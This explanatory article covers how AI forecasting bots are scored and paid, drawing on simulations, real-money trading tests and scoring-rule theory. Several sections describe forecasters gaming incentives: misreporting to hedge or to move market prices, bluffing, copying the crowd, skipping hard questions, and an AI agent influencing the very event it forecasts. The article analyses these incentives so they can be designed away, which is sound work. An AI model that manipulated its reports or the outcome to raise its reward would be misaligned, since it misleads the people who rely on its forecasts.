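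The ruin in the last row is weaker evidence against Kelly betting than it seems. The formula, as Gu and colleagues write it, divides the disagreement by 1 − m even for bets on No, while the standard Kelly stake for those bets divides by m. When Yes is expensive, the resulting stake can be many times the forecaster's wealth, and the simulation lets the forecaster borrow to place the bet. The same rule produced a gain of about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from near-total loss to a gain of more than 200 million percent.

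Gu and colleagues also held accuracy fixed by shifting real market prices to create four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score. When all four were less accurate than the market, the proportional stake lost between 30% and 77%, depending on how large their disagreements with the market were and how often the large ones were right. When all four were more accurate, it gained between 38% and 49%. These accuracy gaps were much larger than any real model's lead over the market, so whether a forecaster made money depended more clearly on accuracy than it does in practice.

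Some of the simulated profit may depend on prices at which nobody could have traded much. In a market on January rainfall in Dallas, Yes on "above 2 inches" cost 98 cents and No cost 5 cents, while Gemini 3 put the probability at 22%. Rainfall did not exceed 2 inches, and the simulated bet on No returned 1,900%. But the market's prices also implied that rainfall above 3 inches was more likely than rainfall above 2 inches, which is impossible and suggests thin trading or stale prices.

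### A month of trading with $200

To test the strategy in real trading, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 Pro agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions towards the proportional stake. Of its 396 orders, 236 filled. It traded in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80.33%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24.2%.

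One market, on whether the US president would sign an executive order between April 19 and 25, accounts for 12% of the profit. The agent bought No at 37 cents because a widely reported order dated from April 18, the day before the period began. It made $19.23 in total when the president signed none that week.

The pilot shows that an agent can carry out the strategy despite fees and unfilled orders. It shows very little about skill, and Gu and colleagues say they did not set out to establish a reliable trading advantage. They report an annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. That interval looks too narrow. The ratio implies that the average daily return was about 0.18 times the standard deviation of daily returns. Over 26 independent days, this puts the average only about 0.9 standard errors above zero, which could easily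 be luck. The agent also often sold before an event resolved, so its profit partly reflects price changes before the outcome was known.

### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger test with real money. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, six models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 each, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They were told to maximise profit. They could search the web and keep notes, but could not put more than 15% of their account into one market. From February 9, they also traded with real money on Polymarket. In the table, the win rate is, among positions held until the event resolved, the share that made money.

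| Model | Kalshi win rate | Kalshi return | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% | 0.00% | 0 |

The best Polymarket result belongs to Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded. On Kalshi, an agent that did nothing would have beaten all six.

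Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the main driver of returns, and the two models with the lowest win rates on Kalshi also had the two worst returns. But GLM-4.7 lost the least money while winning far less often than Grok 4.20. Win rate is also a poor measure of accuracy because it doesn't account for price. Anyone can win often by buying contracts at 95 cents. The benchmark doesn't report probability scores, so we can't tell from it whether these models forecast badly or traded badly.

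The difference between the platforms is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket for the month when both ran. The Kalshi figure looks too large for one month, since the same accounts lost only about 10% of their starting money on average between February 14 and March 9. Losses on Polymarket were still much smaller, but the models chose their own markets there and traded less often. On Kalshi they picked from a fixed list, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather.

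Trading results also depend on when a contest ends. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, so it would have finished a contest ending that day with an impressive profit. By February 11 it had lost most of that gain, and it then lost 9% in a single session when several related bets went wrong together.

### Why accurate forecasts can lose money

A trader's profit depends on both the price paid and whether the trader is right. Someone who pays 92 cents for contracts that win 90% of the time loses an average of 2 cents on each, while someone who pays 35 cents for contracts that win 40% of the time makes an average of 5 cents. Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 study of 222 million prediction-market trades separates these two parts of a return. According to LeCompte, who reviews investment research, the directional part is whether the trader picked the winning outcome, and the execution part is the entry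 price relative to the contract's final value. The nearly two million traders in the study include people who traded only once and about 74,000 bots.

Della Vedova found that skill at picking outcomes was almost unrelated to skill at execution. More accurate traders weren't more profitable. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* explains that they usually bought after the price already reflected the news. Accuracy here means win rate, which a trader can raise by buying late, so the finding doesn't show that better probabilities are worthless.

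In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found a similar pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Successful traders posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accepted existing offers. The agents in Prediction Arena could only accept existing offers. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, and a trader who both buys and sells this way loses that gap on each contract. The agents closed more than half of their positions early, so they often paid this cost, and even a good forecaster might have lost money as a result.

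Training can also make a model more accurate but less profitable. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict from daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators whether Bitcoin's next day would be bullish, bearish or flat. Training rewarded each correct label. The trained model was more accurate than the untrained version but made less money in simulated trading. *The Losing Winner* attributes this to a reward that counted correct days and ignored how far the price moved. For example, a trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 15% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall. The experiment covers one small model and one asset, and the model predicted labels instead of probabilities, so the result is more a warning about the choice of reward than evidence against proper scores.

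### Whether profit belongs in the measure

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue against ranking forecasters by profit because it mixes accuracy with timing, position size and willingness to take risks. The evidence supports them on all three. Della Vedova's accurate traders arrived too late, changing only the betting rule turned Claude Fable 5's 29% gain into a 19% loss, and a few correlated bets turned what remained of Grok 4.20's gain into a loss within hours. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a small preliminary replay of past markets, that rules for choosing and sizing bets improved results while the forecasts stayed the same. Profit is also noisy. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of AI stock traders, a single run covering a year of trading was not enough to distinguish most models.

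Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a harder test than accuracy because a forecaster can't make money by agreeing with the market. That is a good reason to compare forecasters with the market price, but the score gap does this without any trading. Their argument from real stakes is stronger, because only real orders show whether anyone will trade at the quoted price, and traders who plan to use the forecasts need to know that.

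An organiser who wants honest probabilities should therefore pay for the score and publish profit separately. The main reason to pay for profit as well is that a fixed stake rewards forecasters for finding small mispricings, as the previous section showed. Finding them may be worth paying for, but much of the payment will probably depend on luck.

The Brier score is the right measure for comparing forecasters on the same questions at the same time. The score gap shows whether a forecaster is more accurate than the market price. A simulated return can show whether a forecaster's disagreements with that price contain information, even when the forecaster overstates them, provided the organiser fixes the betting rule in advance and uses prices at which someone could have traded. The return on a real account measures the forecaster, its betting rule and its handling of orders together, on one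 exchange over one period. It suits someone deciding whether to give that whole system money.

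## Forecasters that hold their own positions

A developer can enter a bot in a forecasting tournament while the same bot trades on Kalshi for the developer's own account. The forecaster then picks its own bet, whereas in the combined payments above the organiser worked out the bet from the report. In the simplest case, letting the forecaster pick is safer, though it sounds more dangerous.

Suppose the forecaster reports r and separately buys x contracts at the price m, where a negative x means a bet on No. It receives −(r − y)² + x(y − m) and expects

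−(r − q)² − q(1 − q) + x(q − m).

The report appears only in the first term and the position only in the last, so the best report is q whatever the forecaster holds. If it believes 0.60 and the price is 0.50, it buys as many contracts as it can afford and still reports 0.60. The proportional stake rewarded exaggeration because a higher report bought more contracts, but a forecaster with its own account can buy more without raising its report.

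This result holds only if the forecaster values money linearly, its report does not move a price at which it will trade, and neither the forecaster nor its report can affect the event.

### Using the score as insurance

A forecaster that dislikes risk values an extra dollar more when it is poor than when it is rich. Write u′ for its marginal utility, the value it places on one more dollar. Raising the report slightly increases the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens and reduces it in proportion to r if it doesn't. At the best report, the two effects balance:

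q × u′(yes) × (1 − r) = (1 − q) × u′(no) × r,

where u′(yes) and u′(no) are the marginal utilities at the forecaster's total wealth in each case. Rearranging gives the hedging formula:

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × u′(yes)/u′(no).

The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of marginal utilities. Every smooth, strictly proper score gives the same formula.

Suppose the forecaster's positions leave it with wealth of 2 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. If it has logarithmic utility, u′ is 1 divided by wealth, and the ratio of marginal utilities is 1/2. A belief of 0.60 means odds of 1.5, so with a small Brier payment the reported odds are 0.75 and the report is about 0.43. The forecaster believes the event is more likely than not but reports that it is less likely, because a lower report makes the score pay more when its contracts lose, and money is worth more to it then.

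Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). Their no-stakes condition is that the forecaster has no other interest in whether the event happens. If it holds, a risk-averse forecaster's report approaches its belief as the scoring payment shrinks towards zero. If the forecaster has an outside stake, shrinking the payment doesn't bring the report to the belief. In the example, the report stays near 0.43 however little the score pays, because the marginal utilities depend on the 2 and the 1.

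So far the stake was fixed, but a trader chooses its own. If it can trade freely at a fixed price m, it keeps buying until one more contract would add nothing to its expected utility, which happens when

q/(1 − q) × u′(yes)/u′(no) = m/(1 − m).

The left side is also the formula for the reported odds, so a risk-averse forecaster that trades freely does best by reporting the market price, whatever it believes. The organiser then pays for a copy of that price. For example, a forecaster with log utility, wealth of 1 and a belief of 0.60 stakes 20% of its wealth on Yes at a price of 0.50, and ends up with 1.20 or 0.80. The ratio of its marginal utilities is two-thirds. Multiplying its belief odds of 1.5 by this ratio gives reported odds of 1, which is a report of 0.50.

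Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove a version of this result for a forecaster that can bet part of a fixed budget on the event. Its report doesn't change with its belief while it bets some but not all of the budget. Once it bets the whole budget, its report changes with its belief again. If the forecaster in the example could stake only 10% of its wealth, it would report about 0.55.

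Log utility may be a realistic assumption for some AI traders. A developer who tunes a bot by the Kelly criterion is maximising expected log wealth, and hedging increases expected log wealth if the bot's scoring payments go into its trading account.

### How much people hedge

*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of paying people who make both a decision and a forecast. One group received payment for both. The other received payment for only one, chosen at random, so a gain on the forecast couldn't make up for a loss on the decision.

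In the first experiment, 60 participants in London decided whether to trust a partner who might exploit them, and guessed how many of nine others would cooperate in the partner's position. A hedger would trust the partner and then guess low. Nobody seems to have done this, as the average guess among those who trusted was 6.13 when participants were paid for both tasks and 6.18 when they were paid for only one.

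Blanco and colleagues then made the hedge much easier to see. Students in Copenhagen earned 14 or 16 units if they and a partner chose different options, X or Y, and up to 15 for guessing the partner's choice. Anyone who chose X and confidently guessed that the partner would also choose X was sure of at least 15. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students (32.5%) did this, compared with 12 of 74 (16.2%) under random payment. That difference is borderline (p = 0.058). The students' written explanations are more convincing, since 15 of the 40 described the hedge, compared with 2 of the 74. The chance to hedge also affected some students who didn't hedge, because they expected their partners to do so and chose the best reply.

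Armantier and Treich tested larger stakes on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. The students forecast dice rolls whose true probabilities ranged from 3% to 90%, for a Brier payment of up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). Some also received a bonus if the event happened, and others could bet up to 2,000 francs on it. In every group, reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The table shows the probability at which reports switched from too high to too low, and how many points they rose there for each point of true probability, which would be one for an honest forecaster.

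| Payment | Predicted crossing | Observed crossing | Rise in report per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.50 | 0.480 | 0.74 |
| Score, ten times larger | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.29 |
| Imaginary score payments | No prediction | 0.499 | 0.90 |
| Score and 2,000-franc bonus | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.62 |
| Score and 8,000-franc bonus | None, always too low | 0.393 | 0.52 |
| Score and a bet that pays double | 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.54 |
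| Score and a bet that pays fourfold | 0.25 | 0.402 | 0.50 |

Both bonuses lowered the reports, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, but by much less than predicted. When people could also bet, their reports varied less but did not become constant. Raising the score payment tenfold caused the largest loss of information, because people then kept their reports near 50% to protect themselves. Imaginary payments produced the least biased reports, but also noisier ones.

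The students hedged most clearly when the opportunity to hedge was obvious. A developer who searches automatically for the reports that maximise a bot's log wealth doesn't need to notice the opportunity, so the theoretical optimum may predict the bot's reports better than the students' behaviour does.

### Moving the price

Even a forecaster that values money linearly has a reason to misreport if the organiser publishes its report and the market reacts. Suppose the forecaster holds x contracts, publication moves the price a fraction k of the way from m to r, and the forecaster then sells. Leaving out terms that don't contain r, it expects −(r − q)² + λxk(r − m), so its best report is

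r = q + λxk/2.

Suppose λ = 1 and the market price moves a tenth of the way toward the forecaster's report. A forecaster that holds two Yes contracts and believes the probability is 0.60 then reports 0.70. Misreporting lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.01 but raises the proceeds from selling the contracts by 0.02. The formula doesn't include the forecaster's edge, so even a forecaster that agrees with the market misreports. A forecaster reports too high if it holds Yes contracts and too low if it plans to buy them. The incentive disappears if the forecaster keeps its contracts until the event resolves.

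A trade can mislead the market too. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies bluffing, in which a trader bets against its own information to profit later from the mistakes this causes. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and bet on whether the coins match. Alice's coin is fair, while Bob's lands heads 60% of the time. They trade in the order Alice, Bob, Alice, using the Brier market maker described earlier, which starts at 0.50.

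Alice sees heads, so she believes the probability is 0.60. If she moves the price to 0.60, she expects to earn 0.01. Bob then works out that she has heads, compares her coin with his own and moves the price to the correct extreme, which leaves her nothing more to earn. If she moves the price to 0.40 instead, she expects to lose 0.03, but Bob concludes that she has tails and moves the price to the wrong extreme. Alice then moves it to the correct extreme and earns 1.

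Bob wouldn't keep trusting Alice after that, but the example shows why honest trading can't be an equilibrium here. In an equilibrium, no trader gains by changing strategy alone, but Alice gains by bluffing whenever Bob trusts her trades. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading isn't an equilibrium under the logarithmic market maker either, if traders can trade repeatedly and their private signals are independent, as the two coins are.

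The result reverses when the signals are independent once we know the truth. Suppose 1% of a factory's products break within a month if it used good materials, and 10% if it used bad ones. Customers trade on which materials the factory used, and each knows whether their own product broke. Honest trading is then the only equilibrium, because the customers' information overlaps and anyone who waits lets others take the profit first. The coins, by contrast, complement each other, so knowing one makes the other more valuable.

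A trader's last trade is honest in both cases, because the trader has no later chance to profit from misleading others. To make earlier trades more honest, Chen and colleagues propose discounting the payoffs from later ones, which makes bluffing less profitable. The price then converges on the one that would reflect everybody's information, even if traders still bluff along the way. But discounting also reduces the reward for real news that arrives late.

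Neither case fits AI forecasters well, because bots that read the same news and share training data probably have signals that are dependent in both senses. Chen and colleagues do not cover that case.

### Changing the event

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the organiser can influence the event. An AI agent that forecasts its own work breaks this assumption. As the first section showed, such an agent can earn the full Brier reward by causing the event. It can earn the same reward by preventing the event, which is often easier. If the agent also trades, its position gives it a reason to prefer one outcome. For example, an agent that holds ten No contracts gains 1 on average for every ten percentage points by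 which it lowers the chance of success.

*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and trade on whether it will succeed. If they lose nothing by working hard, they may slack off and misreport. If they lose or gain an amount within a certain range by working hard, they report honestly and work as hard as they would without the market. This suggests that organisers should keep trading stakes small compared with what the agent gains or loses from the work itself, although the model covers only two traders and at most four rounds.

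Publishing a forecast can also change the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's belief after publication. Suppose a new product's chance of success is 0.30 + 0.50r, where r is the published forecast, because customers prefer products they expect to survive. A report of 0.60 is a fixed point, with an expected Brier reward of −0.24. A report of 1 raises the chance of success to 0.80 and has an expected reward of −0.20. A forecaster that maximizes its expected reward therefore reports certainty about an event it believes has an 80% chance. If the chance is 0.48 + 0.20r instead, the best report is about 0.63 and the resulting chance is about 0.61.

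Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an organiser can design scoring rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if the forecast's influence is bounded. No such design exists for more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

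Publishing a fixed-point forecast can still cause harm. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 95% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because depositors would panic. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.95 would both be honest, since each would match the bank's chance of failing once published. The expected Brier reward is −0.09 for the first and about −0.05 for the second, so the forecaster does better on average by publishing 0.95 and causing the panic.

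Scoring can also lead a forecaster to recommend the worse option. Suppose an organiser can pick one of two projects, one with a 60% chance of success and one that is certain to fail, and pays the forecaster a Brier reward on the project it recommends. The forecaster expects −0.24 from the first and 0 from the second, so it recommends the project that will fail. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments which keep both the recommendation and the forecast honest amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. In this example, the organiser can add a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier reward. An honest forecaster then expects q² from a project with probability q of success, which is 0.36 for the first project and 0 for the second, so it recommends the first. With any bonus below 1, the forecaster would still prefer some worse projects to better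 ones.

Such payments can strictly reward honesty about a project's expected value, but not about other details, such as how widely its results might vary. If there are several forecasters, the organiser also has to stop them from selling shares short, because a short seller profits when the project fails. Because a share is a stake in the event, a risk-averse forecaster who owns one has a reason to hedge by understating the chance of success.

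### Remedies and their limits

Separating the score from the trading profit prevents hedging only when different people receive the two payments and don't share them. Hedging is still possible if the same owner collects both payments in separate accounts, or if a developer splits the work between a forecasting bot and a trading bot but tunes them for their combined income.

If the organiser seals reports until the forecasters have finished trading and the event has resolved, the reports can't move the price or change the event. Forecasters can still hedge, or influence the event themselves. Sealing makes the forecasts useless for any decision made before the reports are opened.

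Choosing at random whether to pay the score or the trading profit, as Blanco and colleagues did, removes the reason to use one as insurance for the other. But the organiser has to control both payments, and it can cancel profits in a market it runs but not profits a bot has made on Kalshi. A forecaster that dislikes risk may also still have a reason to misreport under the score alone. Even in the laboratory, a few students made choices that looked like hedges, because they wanted to be sure of being right on one of the two tasks, whichever one the draw picked.

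Lottery tickets deal with risk aversion over the score payment. The organiser turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, a method also called binarized scoring. Under the Brier version, the chance is 1 − (r − y)², so a report of 0.60 gives an 84% chance if the event happens and a 64% chance if it doesn't. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, a forecaster that maximises expected utility will maximise its chance of winning, which it does by reporting q.

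An outside position undermines this too, because the prize is worth more to the forecaster when its contracts have lost. In the earlier example, with log utility and wealth of 2 or 1, a small prize again leads to a report of about 0.43, and a prize of 1 leads to about 0.47. According to Armantier and Treich, the method works in theory if the organiser pays everything in tickets, including the trading profit, which again rules out profits from an outside exchange. They also report doubts about how well tickets control people's attitudes to risk in practice.

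If forecasters disclose their positions, the organiser can correct for hedging instead of preventing it. An organiser that knows the forecaster's wealth under each outcome and its attitude to risk can reverse the hedging formula and recover a belief of 0.60 from a report of 0.43. When the forecaster trades freely and its report only repeats the price, the organiser can still infer its belief from its position. For a trader with log utility, staking 20% of its wealth on Yes at a price of 0.50 implies a belief of 0.60.

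Disclosure is less effective against price manipulation. Traders who know the forecaster's position can discount its reports, but they will discount honest reports too, so the forecaster still has to exaggerate to be understood. The corrections for hedging also fail if the forecaster has a position that the organiser doesn't know about. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that, when stakes are hidden, no method based on how a person trades off money between the two outcomes can recover their beliefs without bias, even if the organiser knows their utility function exactly.

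## Letting forecasters choose their questions and bets

Many forecasting contests let a forecaster skip questions, and many trading rules place no bet when a forecast is close to the price. A forecaster may then misreport its belief on a question it answers in order to trigger or avoid a bet, which makes its probabilities less useful to anyone who acts on them. Even if every report is honest, a ranking can be unfair because one forecaster answered easier questions than another, and the prize or the next contract may go to the wrong forecaster.

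### Minimum-edge thresholds

Suppose an organiser adds λ times the trading profit to the Brier reward, but buys a contract only if the report differs from the price by more than 0.05, because it suspects that smaller disagreements are noise. Trading is free, the price is 0.50 and the forecaster believes 0.54. An honest report leads to no trade. A report of 0.56 makes the organiser buy one Yes contract, with an expected profit of 0.04, and lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0004. Reporting 0.56 therefore gives the forecaster a higher expected total reward than honesty whenever λ is above 0.01.

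A forecaster who lies to trigger the trade loses the least expected score by reporting just past the threshold, so reports cluster there. At λ = 1, a forecaster with any belief between about 0.502 and 0.55 does best to report slightly more than 0.55, so the organiser can't tell these beliefs apart.

A threshold equal to the real trading cost does no such harm. If fees are 0.05 per contract, a forecaster who believes 0.54 and buys at 0.50 loses 0.01 on average, so it has no reason to trigger the trade. If the threshold is below the cost, the forecaster instead reports a probability closer to the price. With the same fees and a threshold of 0.02, an honest report of 0.54 triggers a losing trade, which the forecaster can avoid by reporting 0.52.

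An organiser that wants to trade only on disagreements larger than the exchange's fees can charge the forecaster an imaginary fee. If its threshold is 0.05, it should deduct a total of 0.05 per contract from the profit it pays, whatever the exchange charges. The threshold then equals the forecaster's cost, so honest reporting is optimal again. The fee also reduces the reward for finding mispricings. At a market price of 0.50, a forecaster who believes 0.60 expects a profit of 0.05 per contract instead of 0.10.

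Thresholds on scoring, like thresholds on trading, give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. To discourage bots that copy the market, an organiser might pay the score gap, which is the price's squared error minus the forecaster's, only on reports more than 0.05 from the price. If the price is 0.50, a forecaster who believes 0.54 would earn nothing by reporting it, but a report of 0.56 would have an expected score gap of 0.0012. The threshold is unnecessary because a copied price already has a score gap of zero.

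### Averages, sums and returns

The next table shows five questions and a well-informed forecaster's probabilities, which we treat as the true ones. The last column assumes a $1 bet, without fees, on the side the forecaster thinks is underpriced.

| Event | Price | Belief | Expected Brier reward | Expected score gap | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large dam fails | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.0004 | 2% |
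| The central bank cuts rates | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.210 | 0.0400 | 40% |
| An outsider wins an election | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.160 | 0.0100 | 100% |
| A prime minister survives the year | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.038 | 0.0036 | 7% |
| A bill passes | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.0100 | 25% |

If the organiser ranks forecasters by their mean Brier reward over the questions they answer, a forecaster does best by answering only the dam question, which is the easiest. If the ranking uses return on money staked, the forecaster should bet only on the outsider. If the organiser adds up the score gaps and counts skipped questions as zero, the forecaster should answer all five, because each has a positive expected gap. The sum needs a baseline such as the price, because a plain Brier reward is never above zero and a forecaster could get the best possible total by answering nothing.

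Suppose three bots hold exactly these beliefs and report them honestly, but answer different questions.

| Bot | Questions answered | Mean Brier reward | Sum of score gaps | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | −0.134 | 0.064 | 35% |
| B | Dam and prime minister | −0.024 | 0.004 | 4% |
| C | Outsider | −0.160 | 0.010 | 100% |

B ranks first by mean, A by sum and C by return, although all three forecasters know the same things. Requiring a minimum number of answers only partly solves the problem, because B would still rank first if the minimum were two.

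Return on stake can also lead to false reports when every question is compulsory. If the organiser sets the stake in proportion to the gap between the report and the market price, a forecaster can skip a bet by reporting the price. In this example, it gets the highest return by reporting the market price on every question except the outsider, such as 0.90 for the prime minister and 0.50 for the rate cut. Total profit doesn't reward this, because dropping a profitable bet lowers the total.

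Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out which questions a forecaster should skip when it is judged by its mean Brier score, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A forecaster with a mean score of 0.16 should avoid every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the probability exactly. If it forecasts anything between 40% and 60%, its average gets worse whatever happens.

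Scoring forecasters by their average improvement over the crowd changes which questions they avoid. If the crowd says an event has a 5% chance and a forecaster is certain it won't happen, answering 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so answering would lower their averages. In the comments on an earlier forum version, Sempere gives the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail. The difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal in practice but barely affects the score. The comments also mention multiplying the scores on important questions as a remedy. This keeps reports honest if the organiser fixes the multipliers in advance.

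### How Metaculus handles skipped questions

Sempere and Lawsen found a different problem with Metaculus's 2021 points system, which rewarded answering as many questions as possible. One of them, a top-50 forecaster there, judged that someone could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast. Metaculus dropped points as its main score in late 2023. Since March 2024 it has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, counting each skipped question as zero, and based prize shares on the square of that sum.

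This method had a large effect on the rankings in the Spring 2026 tournament for bots, in which Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Two bots, futuresearch and winstonBot, had top-five averages but finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 questions. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points on 288 questions. To match its total, futuresearch would have needed an average of about 107 on its 51 questions.

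Metaculus uses the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions, and because the sum encourages bots to answer more of them. These are good reasons, but the sum measures volume as well as skill. Preseen-Chestnut had the same average as the second-place bot but finished fifth because it had answered about 60 fewer questions. To compare bots with professional forecasters, Metaculus used only the 99 questions that both groups faced. The bot team trailed the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but led on numeric ones. These samples are small, but a bot team that could choose to answer only numeric questions might have appeared to beat the professionals.

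A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software behind Good Judgment Open, defended summed relative scores in the comments on Sempere's forum post. He argued that these scores direct forecasters to questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast, and that copying the crowd earns no more than skipping. The second claim is true if the baseline is the score of the crowd's combined forecast, because copying that forecast then earns exactly zero. But if the baseline is the average of the rivals' scores, Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the rivals' average forecast never does worse than skipping, and it can do better. For example, if two rivals report 0.40 and 0.80, a third forecaster can copy their average, 0.60. If the event happens, the rivals' squared errors average 0.20 and the copier's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.40 and 0.36, so the copier gains 0.04 either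 way.

The Peer score uses the average of rivals' scores, and Metaculus says its community forecast typically gets a positive Peer score. Forecasters therefore still have an incentive to copy the community forecast under the new scoring system, but Metaculus has made copying harder. It hides the community forecast at first on many tournament questions. Its bot tournaments mainly use "spot" scores, which by default count only the forecast standing when the community forecast becomes visible.

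### Filling in missing answers

The organiser can enter a forecast for each question a forecaster skips, rather than scoring the skip as zero. Skipping then has the same effect as submitting that forecast, so under a strictly proper score it never does better on average than answering honestly. If the organiser enters 0.50 for the questions that bot B skipped, B's mean Brier reward over all five questions becomes −0.160, worse than A's −0.134.

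Sempere and Lawsen suggest entering the community median for skipped questions and averaging over all questions. They prefer this to a relative score because entering the median penalises people who leave a bad median uncorrected. But summing relative scores produces the same ranking if the baseline is the same median, because a skipped question then gains or loses nothing against the median under either method. The difference is in how the scores feel to forecasters, as noted in the forum version. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a variant of this idea, multiplying a forecaster's average normalised score by the share of questions answered so that skipped questions count as average performance.

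The forecast that the organiser enters for a skipped question shouldn't contain newer information than the forecaster had. Otherwise, the forecaster can score better by skipping than by answering honestly. ForecastBench gives entrants market prices that are ten days old. Those prices have a mean squared error of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the day forecasts are due. If the benchmark filled gaps with the newer prices, a model with no information beyond the old prices would score better by leaving questions blank.

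### How ForecastBench compares different question sets

ForecastBench makes most answers compulsory. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, explain that it publishes 500 questions every two weeks and gives entrants one day to submit. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, a model needs forecasts for 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters 0.5 for any that are missing. Entrants can't avoid hard questions within a round, but models from different years face different rounds. The benchmark therefore adjusts each squared error for difficulty:

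adjusted error = squared error − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which sets out this formula, notes that the adjustment doesn't affect whether a score is proper, because a forecaster has almost no influence on the difficulty terms.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how the benchmark estimates question difficulty. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and their difficulty is the squared error of the market price. The other half come from data series such as inflation rates. For these, a statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes a similar joint estimate, borrowed from educational testing.

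In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, designed these tests itself. The method needs some overlap between question sets. GPT-4.5 and the human superforecasters shared no questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through other models that shared questions with each.

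On market questions, the adjustment amounts to scoring a forecaster against the market, so one that copies the price on the due date gains nothing. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Part of the shortfall arose because entrants saw older prices.

The adjustment isn't completely neutral. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 0.50, and worst when it is near 0 or 1. The difference between best and worst is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Correcting for the humans' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006. But if entrants could choose their questions, they could easily raise their rank by picking those with prices near 0.50.

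Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", defined as 100 × (1 − √(average squared error)). In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed that this index was strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index rewards reporting 0 or 1. With ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the forecaster's belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

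The index is also a poor guide to changes over time, because it includes the average difficulty of all questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. An auditor should compare adjusted errors instead.

### Choosing between the three designs

Which design is best depends on what the organiser wants to reward.

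| Design | When to use it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory set | To compare skill | Everyone answers the same questions with the same deadline |
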